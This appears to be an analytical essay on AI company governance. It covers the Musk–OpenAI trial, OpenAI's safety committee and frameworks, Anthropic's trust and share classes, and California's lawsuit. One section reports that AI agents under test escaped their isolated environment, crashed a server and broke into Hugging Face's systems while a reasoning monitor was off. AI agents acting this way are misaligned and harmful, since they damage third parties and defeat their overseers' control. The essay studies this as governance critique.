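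Musk, a donor to OpenAI, sued it in federal court in August 2024 for breach of charitable trust. If a donor gives money for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms, the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had instead used his donations to build an $800 billion business. He also accused them of unjust enrichment, or profiting at the charity's expense, and accused Microsoft of helping them.

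Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo also confronted Brockman with an old journal entry in which Brockman had called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit business and cut Musk out. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions, according to The Decoder (2026). Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to make it part of his car company, Tesla.

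Musk wanted up to $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone (Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit*). A court would first have had to decide whether his conversations with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust and, if so, whether the two men had breached it.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide either question. He had three years to sue, which meant the alleged breach, or his discovery of it, had to date from August 2021 or later. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations ended in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he hadn't known about it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion and, by his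 account, ended the limits on investors' profits.

The verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The jurors answered only the question about timing, so they did not decide whether Musk's gifts carried conditions or whether Altman and Brockman had honoured them. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, overstated the verdict when he told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts".

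Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The appeal may be difficult, because appeals judges seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this jury's finding. If he won the appeal, he would probably get another chance to argue his claims rather than an immediate victory.

A time limit of this kind makes it harder to enforce a charity's purpose. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps: a for-profit arm in 2019, much larger investments in 2023 and ordinary shares in 2025. A donor who sues at the first step may have little evidence that the mission has suffered, but one who waits until the change is obvious may find that the time limit began to run years earlier. Regulators can watch a company continuously, so they are better placed than donors to deal with gradual change, if they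 choose to act.

### What the safety committee has done

The trial produced the best public evidence about the SSC. Kolter testified on 12 May that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked on many other occasions for information or more data before its final review, and the wait had delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

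This is evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI does. A board can delay one model without risking the company, because the delay threatens nobody's job and few engineers would resign over it. The power to dismiss a chief executive is much greater, but OpenAI's board could barely use it in 2023.

However, outsiders cannot judge the committee from Kolter's testimony, because OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays that mattered little to them. It would be much more impressive if one of the delays had lost the company a month of sales to a rival.

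The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the charity employed anyone to help them oversee the business, though the charity had hired staff to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the charity was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the charity doesn't do, but his description leaves out the charity's main power over the business.

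If the SSC has too few people, the charity's board is partly responsible, because it has either not asked the business for more or not insisted. Term 13 requires the business to give the charity, free of charge, the people and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the charity's board decides. The board could demand a team of engineers to examine the next model for the SSC, and the business would have to provide them.

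Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with eight more because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called three "potentially noncompliant" and marked the rest as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Even these long-standing opponents of the restructuring proved no breach, but they could hardly have done so, because the committee's contract, records and dealings with the attorneys general are all private.

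OpenAI could have answered some of these questions in the annual report. The memorandum sets no due date, but the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the report would naturally have been due within a year of that date. None seems to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI may be following a different schedule, which it could easily announce. Until it publishes a report, the public has to rely on testimony from a lawsuit that OpenAI tried to have dismissed.

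### Two boards with mostly the same people

The charity has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on the board of the business. If the other two, Kolter and Christiano, concluded that the business was ignoring the mission and wanted to replace its directors, they would need four more votes, assuming a simple majority decides. All four would have to come from directors they wanted to replace.

Overlap between the boards has some advantages. Directors who sit on both know what the business is doing, which a separate charity board might not. OpenAI also had a single board for both organisations before 2025. That board put the mission first in everything, but the shared directors must now also weigh shareholders' interests when they act for the business. To address this, the memorandum provides for annual training on the two sets of duties, given by outside lawyers and the business's compliance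 chief.

Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that use OpenAI's products heavily, and OpenAI features both companies on its website. A majority of the business's directors must be independent, but the business's own board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who is also a manager, so the company easily meets the requirement if "independent" only means not being a manager.

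*OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, accuses OpenAI of a pattern of self-dealing, citing evidence from the Musk trial. Its main example is a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. A director can own part of a supplier without doing anything wrong, especially if they stay out of the decision to buy from it. But a charity's board is supposed to provide independent judgement, which is harder to trust when directors share so many interests with the business. The report is less reliable on OpenAI's mission. It repeats the claim that OpenAI removed safety from it in the restructuring, though the central clause of OpenAI's certificate had never contained the word "safety".

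Christiano was appointed on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline. He led alignment research at OpenAI before founding a research nonprofit, and he has warned for years that humans could lose control of advanced AI. *OpenAI Report Card* describes the timing as more like a publicity move, since OpenAI was then under heavy criticism over safety. The timing does look convenient, but a company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen someone much less likely to object. Christiano will also have access to information that the critics lack, though he would still need allies to win a vote.

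### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hardest test of the new structure came in July 2026, less than nine months after it began, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI didn't realise its agents were responsible until about a week after the attack, after Hugging Face had made it public.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites OpenAI's technical report, staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed its security tests three days later. A system OpenAI uses to monitor its models' reasoning was not running on those tests.

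Each of these was a decision about safety, so the directors' duty to consider only the mission should have covered it. But employees made the decisions within hours or days, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of them in time. The committee's mandate includes model development, but its most specific power is to stop a release, and the agents did their damage before there was anything to release. A committee that reviews finished models can't prevent this kind of accident unless it also sets rules for testing and has staff who check that engineers follow them.

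Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained access to other organisations' systems without permission, though it considers OpenAI's case the most serious. Any developer that tests powerful agents faces the same danger, so it would be unfair to conclude that the charity made OpenAI less safe than its rivals. But the incident is also a reason to doubt that the charity's control has made OpenAI noticeably more careful than companies that no charity controls.

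OpenAI responded more openly than the law required. It published a technical report in August and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own investigation. The SSC is overseeing the company's internal inquiry. OpenAI also paused some training and testing of its next model. In November it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR and three other outside organisations would work on its premises to examine how well its models behave and how well it monitors them.

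These assessors may learn more about OpenAI's testing than a part-time committee could. But OpenAI invited them, and the memorandum doesn't oblige it to do so again. The charity could make the arrangement permanent by using the SSC's approval right to require outside assessment before each large round of tests. That would also give the committee some of the expert staff it seems to lack.

### California's lawsuit

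California Attorney General Bonta's office opened an investigation into the break-in and, on 16 November 2026, sued OpenAI's business and the charity that oversees it. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It attributes this to a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

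Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

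The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the state is right, it did not get the information it needed through the regular meetings and timely disclosures promised in the memorandum, even about the most serious safety failure since the agreement. A company facing a lawsuit has reasons to be careful about what it hands over, but OpenAI had promised to be more open with this regulator than an ordinary company.

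Bonta negotiated the memorandum, but the title of his complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. These laws may be easier to use than the memorandum. To show that directors had broken term 8, the state would need evidence that they had considered something other than the mission, and a director could reply that faster testing was the best way to serve it. A nuisance claim requires the state to show that OpenAI's conduct endangers the public, regardless of whether its directors believed they were benefiting humanity.

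## Control by trustees and founders: Anthropic

A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects four of the company's seven directors, and seven of its founders control the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide. No charity controls Anthropic. The public has been able to buy shares since November 2026, but those shares carry very little power.

### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

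When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, it pointed to a weakness in ordinary company law. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors tend to put shareholders first. Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining over prices and terms, but people who never deal with the company cannot, even if its products harm them. Anthropic expected AI to affect those people more than any earlier technology had, and thought the law had not kept up.

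Because Anthropic is a PBC, its directors could weigh the public's interests, but they still answered only to shareholders. The company therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which votes for directors but earns nothing when the share price rises. In the earlier example of a model that finds flaws in software, shareholders would make an extra $3.1 billion from an early sale. The trustees would get none of it, so they would have no personal reason to hurry.

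Anthropic expected the trustees to intervene in extreme events, such as a decision about a model that might cause a catastrophe, and not in everyday business, where it thought profit and public benefit seldom conflicted. This works if the dangerous decision is easy to recognise. But if a company releases twenty models in a row, each a week too early, the trustees may not see any single release as extreme enough to act on.

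### The trustees and their seats on the board

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Only one of the original five, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee in October 2026. One seat was empty, and the other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

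The first trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the board of OpenAI's charity. None of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust's main job is to choose directors, so good judgement about people may be more useful than technical skill. But the trustees also have to notice when directors have misjudged a technical risk, and they may need outside help with that.

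In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls the choice of five people as trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also observes that the founders helped select the first trustees, which might preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

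The LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves an aim, in this case the same aim as Anthropic's. An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT's trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They must therefore give shareholders' financial interests some weight, whereas the directors of OpenAI's charity owe their duty to its mission alone.

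Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and that the delay would give the company time to correct mistakes in an experimental design. In 2024 the trust chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps. By April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis joined the board, directors chosen by the trust held four of the seven seats.

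Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The trust therefore went at least four months without the majority it was entitled to. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

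### What trustees can do between elections

The trustees can remove directors they have elected without waiting for an annual meeting. They have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), which cites the prospectus. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. The trust usually has to do so indirectly, by persuading directors or replacing them.

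Suppose the trustees hear on Monday that Anthropic will release the flaw-finding model on Friday, and they think this is reckless. They can advise the board to wait. If the directors refuse, the trustees can replace some of them and hope the new ones overrule management before Friday. The threat of replacement may be enough to change the directors' minds, but it is a clumsy way to delay one release, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can order a halt.

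Before the listing, the trust also had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. This gave trustees time to act through their directors, but it wasn't a veto.

Anthropic's safety policy gives the trustees a more direct power, as Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, normally decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to go ahead. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers are already creating, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

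The veto is well placed. The argument that "somebody else will do it anyway" can justify almost any level of danger, and here people with no shares have to accept it before the company can act on it. However, the rule is part of a company policy. Sharma also asks who ensures that managers get approval before they proceed, and how the company would settle a disagreement among managers, directors and trustees.

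The trustees also wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its progress towards goals such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Anthropic plans to publish one every year, which is more than Delaware requires of a PBC. But Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment, and the trustees' commentary is about two pages long.

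### Five classes of shares

Anthropic describes its structure in the prospectus as "novel". It divides money and votes among five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
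| T | The LTBT, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the board, and has no vote on general matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without supervoting shares, he and his co-founders could have lost control to the new shareholders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned the shares to prevent this and to insulate the founders from outside pressure.

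The seven founders in the group are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, isn't in it (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). A majority of the group decides how to cast the Class F vote. If they can't reach a majority, the vote follows the Class A shareholders' split. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%, but they lose it if the group has fewer than three members for 90 days.

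Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the listing price, the pledges were worth about $112 billion in total, not far below the $130 billion OpenAI's charity received in its restructuring. But the founders would keep joint control even if they gave away 98% of their shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, so after honouring the pledges they would control most of the general vote with about 2% of the company.

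Donors can sometimes give shares to charity and keep the votes attached to them. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic also has a Public Benefit Fund, to which it has given roughly a twentieth of the company in the form of 846.8 million Class N shares. They were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. Unlike OpenAI's Foundation, the fund gets money from its shares but no control over the business.

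### Who would win a disagreement?

Suppose the trustees believe that a director has been approving dangerous models too easily. The result depends on which seat the director holds.

| Proposal | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a director elected by the trust | Trustees | Founders and public | The director goes |
| Remove one of the other three directors | Trustees and public | Founders | The director stays |
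| Remove one of the other three directors | Public | Nobody, because the founders can't agree | The director goes |
| Reduce the trust's power | Founders and employees | Trustees | The trust loses power, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Reduce the trust's power | Public | Founders and trustees | Nothing changes |

Sharma notes that one of the four board seats the trustees fill requires additional approval, so they can fill only three of the seven by themselves. Investors have also lost influence. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat to represent their views directly, but since the listing the founders, with their 50.1%, have decided every seat that the trust doesn't.

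Only the board can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The four directors elected by the trust could outvote the other three to do so if all four agreed. But Amodei and the other founders could then ask employees to help them weaken the trust. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, though Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties have to agree.

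In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, as it had the legal right to do, but employees got the decision reversed by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have votes of their own on some matters. Their influence might help the mission, since many of them joined because of it, but they might also oppose a long delay that could reduce the value of their shares. The trustees would need to explain themselves to the staff much better than OpenAI's directors did.

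### What investors agreed to

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The banks handling the sale then used their right to buy another 147 million shares, bringing the total sold to 1.127 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed. Investors paid $93.5 billion for roughly 6% of the company, and about $91.6 billion of that went to Anthropic before fees.

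The prospectus states that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. It also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and explains that safety assessments may lead Anthropic to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Anyone who bought shares has therefore accepted that the company may turn down revenue for the sake of safety.

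This partly answers Friedman's complaint that executives who pursue social aims are spending other people's money without permission. But investors have agreed only that directors will balance profit against other interests, and Anthropic doesn't promise in the prospectus that the mission will come first. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to claim a grand mission and still sound like a normal business. He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, though the company delayed training its next model about a month later.

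Investors don't seem to mind having so little power. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, since 1980 technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with the most promising companies can probably demand the most control, so the control may not have caused the returns. The figures measure only shareholders' returns, and a company can reward its shareholders while harming everybody else.

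Investors can still put financial pressure on the founders without having a vote. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on the whole structure. A public share price makes the financial cost of caution visible every day.

Sharma proposes that boards test their readiness by asking what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could probably afford one. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand even before the listing. Losing a quarter's sales would use less than 15% of that, and delaying one model would cost much less because customers could keep using the old ones. Several delays in a row would be harder to afford, since Anthropic would still owe most of its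 computing bills. The main obstacles to a single delay are likely to be rivals, staff and the share price.

### Early doubts about the trust

People who worried about AI safety were among the trust's first critics. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe, saying it was unlikely to get such an unusual design right the first time. But it didn't say how large the majorities had to be, and the trust agreement was private. Critics pointed out that the trust might be powerless if Amazon, Google and a few other investors could vote to abolish it. An activist investor might buy enough shares to do this, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell when the price rose.

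The new share classes make that takeover much harder. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares normally carry no votes, and nobody can buy a majority of the general vote while the founders hold Class F. Anthropic also filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, less than three weeks after loops had called for the agreement to be published. The main doubt now is whether insiders, rather than outsiders, could overrule the trustees.

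The trust agreement is also hard for outsiders to enforce. According to Sharma, shareholders can go to court over it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that much until the case ends. With the company worth $1.5 trillion, that stake would probably be worth around $100 billion, even after leaving out the shares that don't count. By contrast, $2 million of shares in a listed PBC is enough to sue directors for failing to balance its interests. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce the agreement, but none of them is a public official like the attorneys general who bargained with OpenAI.

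### Do the founders answer to anybody?

Popular AI objects that the structure concentrates authority in a small group, whose views on safety and acceptable uses could shape Claude for years. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery" (Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*). Good intentions are hard to check from outside, and the founders could change their minds, fall out or prove wrong about AI while still controlling the general vote.

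Anthropic's trustees and founders face some checks. Directors elected by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, whereas only Musk can dismiss Musk at SpaceX. The founders also have to agree among themselves, and if they can't, ordinary shareholders decide. But customers, voters and people harmed by a model have no part in these checks, and the trustees' independence is less secure if the founders can weaken the trust with their employees' help.

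Founder control may also protect the mission when a trust would act too slowly. Shareholders who cared mainly about revenue might have wanted Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, and its leaders could refuse without fearing a hostile vote. Whether this is a good way to run a powerful company depends heavily on who the founders are. Seven people with different values could use the same 50.1% to vote down safeguards that other shareholders wanted, though they couldn't use it to remove the directors the trust elected.

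Eventually the founders will leave. Once the Class F share lapses, the trust will still elect most of the board, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. The trustees will then matter much more. The old worry about outside investors will also grow, because the founders will no longer have a block of votes to stop them from winning shareholder votes.

### Ben & Jerry's and Novo Nordisk

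Other companies have tried to protect a purpose from their owners. When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million, it agreed to an independent board that would look after the brand and its social mission. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and the power to appoint the chief executive.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Its owner, Unilever, got around the decision the following year by selling the brand's Israeli business to a local company that would keep selling there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, failed to get an emergency order blocking the sale, and later settled. It sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza, and in 2025 it alleged that Unilever had removed the brand's chief executive for supporting its activism.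 In December 2025 Unilever's ice cream business became a separate company, Magnum, which soon introduced rules that forced out the board's chair.

Ben & Jerry's independent board had a contract but couldn't choose the people who ran the business, so it had to go to court each time they ignored it. Anthropic's trustees have little authority over any particular decision, but they elect most of the directors, who can dismiss the managers. This is probably the stronger position, as long as the trustees fill those board seats and the founders don't change the rules. Even the weaker arrangement can achieve something, since Ben & Jerry's kept speaking out on politics for two decades under an owner that often disliked what it said.

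Danish companies have given guardians much more power. A charitable foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, with about 28% of its shares and 77% of the votes. In an often quoted Danish comparison, about 60% of foundation-owned companies survived for 40 years, compared with 10% of others. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and his colleagues also found that foundation-owned companies borrow less and replace their managers less often. These companies have performed at least as well financially as other listed Danish companies.

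These figures show that a company can do well without ordinary shareholders in charge. They are weaker evidence that foundations make companies last. Founders often hand a business to a foundation only after it has succeeded, and a foundation that won't sell protects it from disappearing in a takeover. A company can also last a long time without serving the public, as a foundation-owned tobacco company could.

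Novo Nordisk's foundation used its voting power in 2025 to change the company's board within weeks. It was unhappy with the board's response to the company's falling position in the market for obesity drugs, and wanted to replace more directors than the board did. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair took over. The foundation acted to make the business more competitive, which also protected the value of its shares. Anthropic's trustees have no shares to protect, so they are freer to replace directors for being too competitive, but they have not yet done so.

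## Promises developers make about safety and pace

Staff cannot use a mission about humanity to decide whether to release a particular model on a given day. They need rules for that, and developers publish some of their rules as promises.

If the developer of the model described earlier, which finds flaws in software, promises to "release it responsibly", it has committed itself to almost nothing. It could instead promise not to sell the model until outside testers had spent 200 hours trying and failing to make it attack a bank. The promise could also require the developer to publish the testers' report and to pay $4 billion to victims of cybercrime if it broke its word. This promise has a clear trigger and a required act, and outsiders can check it. The penalty also exceeds the $3.1 billion that shareholders gain from an early sale, whereas a penalty of $1 billion would still leave them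 better off if the company broke the promise.

Few of the promises that developers have actually made would pass all four of these tests.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and start assisting it, but only if the rival is a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, and says a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. A company that kept this promise would abandon its main business just as it was about to become most valuable.

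But it is unclear when the promise applies. OpenAI didn't define "value-aligned" or name anyone to judge whether a rival is careful enough, so its own executives would have to make both judgments about a company they compete with for customers and staff. They would also have to estimate the rival's chance of success without seeing its unreleased models.

The promise also applies only if the rival is ahead of OpenAI. If Altman is right that OpenAI will have AGI by the end of 2026, the company is itself well within the two years and can say that nobody is ahead of it. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so each could say the same almost indefinitely. The promise suits a situation where one developer is clearly ahead, as OpenAI's founders feared Google would be.

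The promise is also vague about what OpenAI would have to do, since "assisting" could mean lending a few engineers or handing over the whole company. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, took the second possibility seriously. During talks over Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, he insisted that Microsoft should have no right to veto a future sale of OpenAI, because a sale was the most likely way to join forces with a safer project. Altman told him that Microsoft wouldn't agree, according to Long Yue's Chinese article *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* ("A rupture that changed AI"), which is based on reporting by The Atlantic. An investor with such a veto could make the promise very hard to keep, even if its wording stayed the same.

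The promise is still in OpenAI's Charter, but Not For Private Gain found little public indication of how the company now regards it. The paper asked OpenAI to explain in its first annual report whether it is still committed to the promise and how it has prepared to keep it. One simple way to prepare would be for the Safety and Security Committee to decide each year whether any rival meets the promise's conditions, and to publish its decision.

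### What safety frameworks commit developers to

In safety frameworks, developers set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Most use "if-then" rules. For example, a developer might test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If the model scores above a threshold, the developer must have matching protections in place, such as filters on the model's answers or better security around its weights. If it can't provide them, it should pause.

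In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to score the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published them. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. It may be unfair to expect a young industry to match nuclear power, but immature science can't explain this gap, because at least one developer had already made each of the commitments behind the 54% score.

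Most of the frameworks were weak on the features that make a promise binding:

- **Trigger:** Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity.
- **Required act:** Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development.
- **Check:** Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, let alone outside ones.

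Several companies also measured their models' risk relative to that of competitors' models. If every developer becomes less careful at the same time, none of them breaks such a promise.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and a developer with a vague framework might still be careful in practice. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of what companies had done. From 2023 onwards, 16 companies had made eight commitments to the US government, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. The researchers used a detailed rubric to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting weights was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

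A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing publicly about it would also have scored zero. The study therefore measures how often outsiders can confirm that companies kept their promises, which is probably less often than companies kept them. A high score doesn't guarantee safety either, since agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face the following year.

### Anthropic and pausing alone

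Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In it, the company committed to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The commitment did not depend on what its rivals did.

The third version, from 2026, drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who also helped write Not For Private Gain's review of OpenAI, listed this among nine complaints about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

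A company can reasonably argue for dropping a promise to pause alone, because a pause by one company may let a less careful developer take the lead. If it no longer intends to keep that promise, it should say so, because governments and rivals may be relying on it.

But under the old rule, Anthropic could have to stop because of evidence about its own model. If each developer will pause only when the others do, alarming test results at one company might not lead any of them to pause. The trustees can still accept or reject an argument that relies heavily on what rivals are doing. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, but that depends on the company's leaders changing their minds. Outsiders can't observe such a change, and the leaders' jobs give them strong reasons to avoid it.

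Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They also found that unless a company records what it changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is adapting sensibly or backing away from its commitments.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's strategy for deciding when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with a California law and a European code of practice. OpenAI can face penalties in California if it breaks the newer framework, which Not For Private Gain rates as the weaker of the two.

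| Question | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if a model reaches a "critical" level of danger in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research? | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Do outsiders test the models and safeguards? | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough? | An internal Safety Advisory Group | The group does not have this responsibility |
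| Does it cover models that OpenAI uses only internally? | Yes | Mostly not |

The last row matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not yet on sale. Anthropic has done something similar. Calvin complains that it was the first company to write a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, which contains nothing binding about internal use.

These companies have kept their most demanding promises out of the documents they wrote for regulators, as any company's lawyers would probably advise. A developer can sincerely intend to keep a broad promise and still not want to be fined for breaching some detail of it, so a law that punishes developers for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write easier ones.

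In August 2026, OpenAI made a preliminary finding that its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. The company paused some training and testing, so the framework seems to have had some effect. However, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a critical model would need. It had planned to add them to the framework before any model reached that level, but had not updated the document since April 2025.

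OpenAI announced in August that it would now do so. By the time Not For Private Gain published its review in September, the company had designated Astra as critical, restarted its largest training run and said it would release Astra soon, but it had not published the update. OpenAI was protecting the model with isolated test environments, extra monitoring and tighter security for the weights. These may be good measures, but OpenAI chose them while it was trying to finish the product, which a framework should prevent.

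### Six weeks

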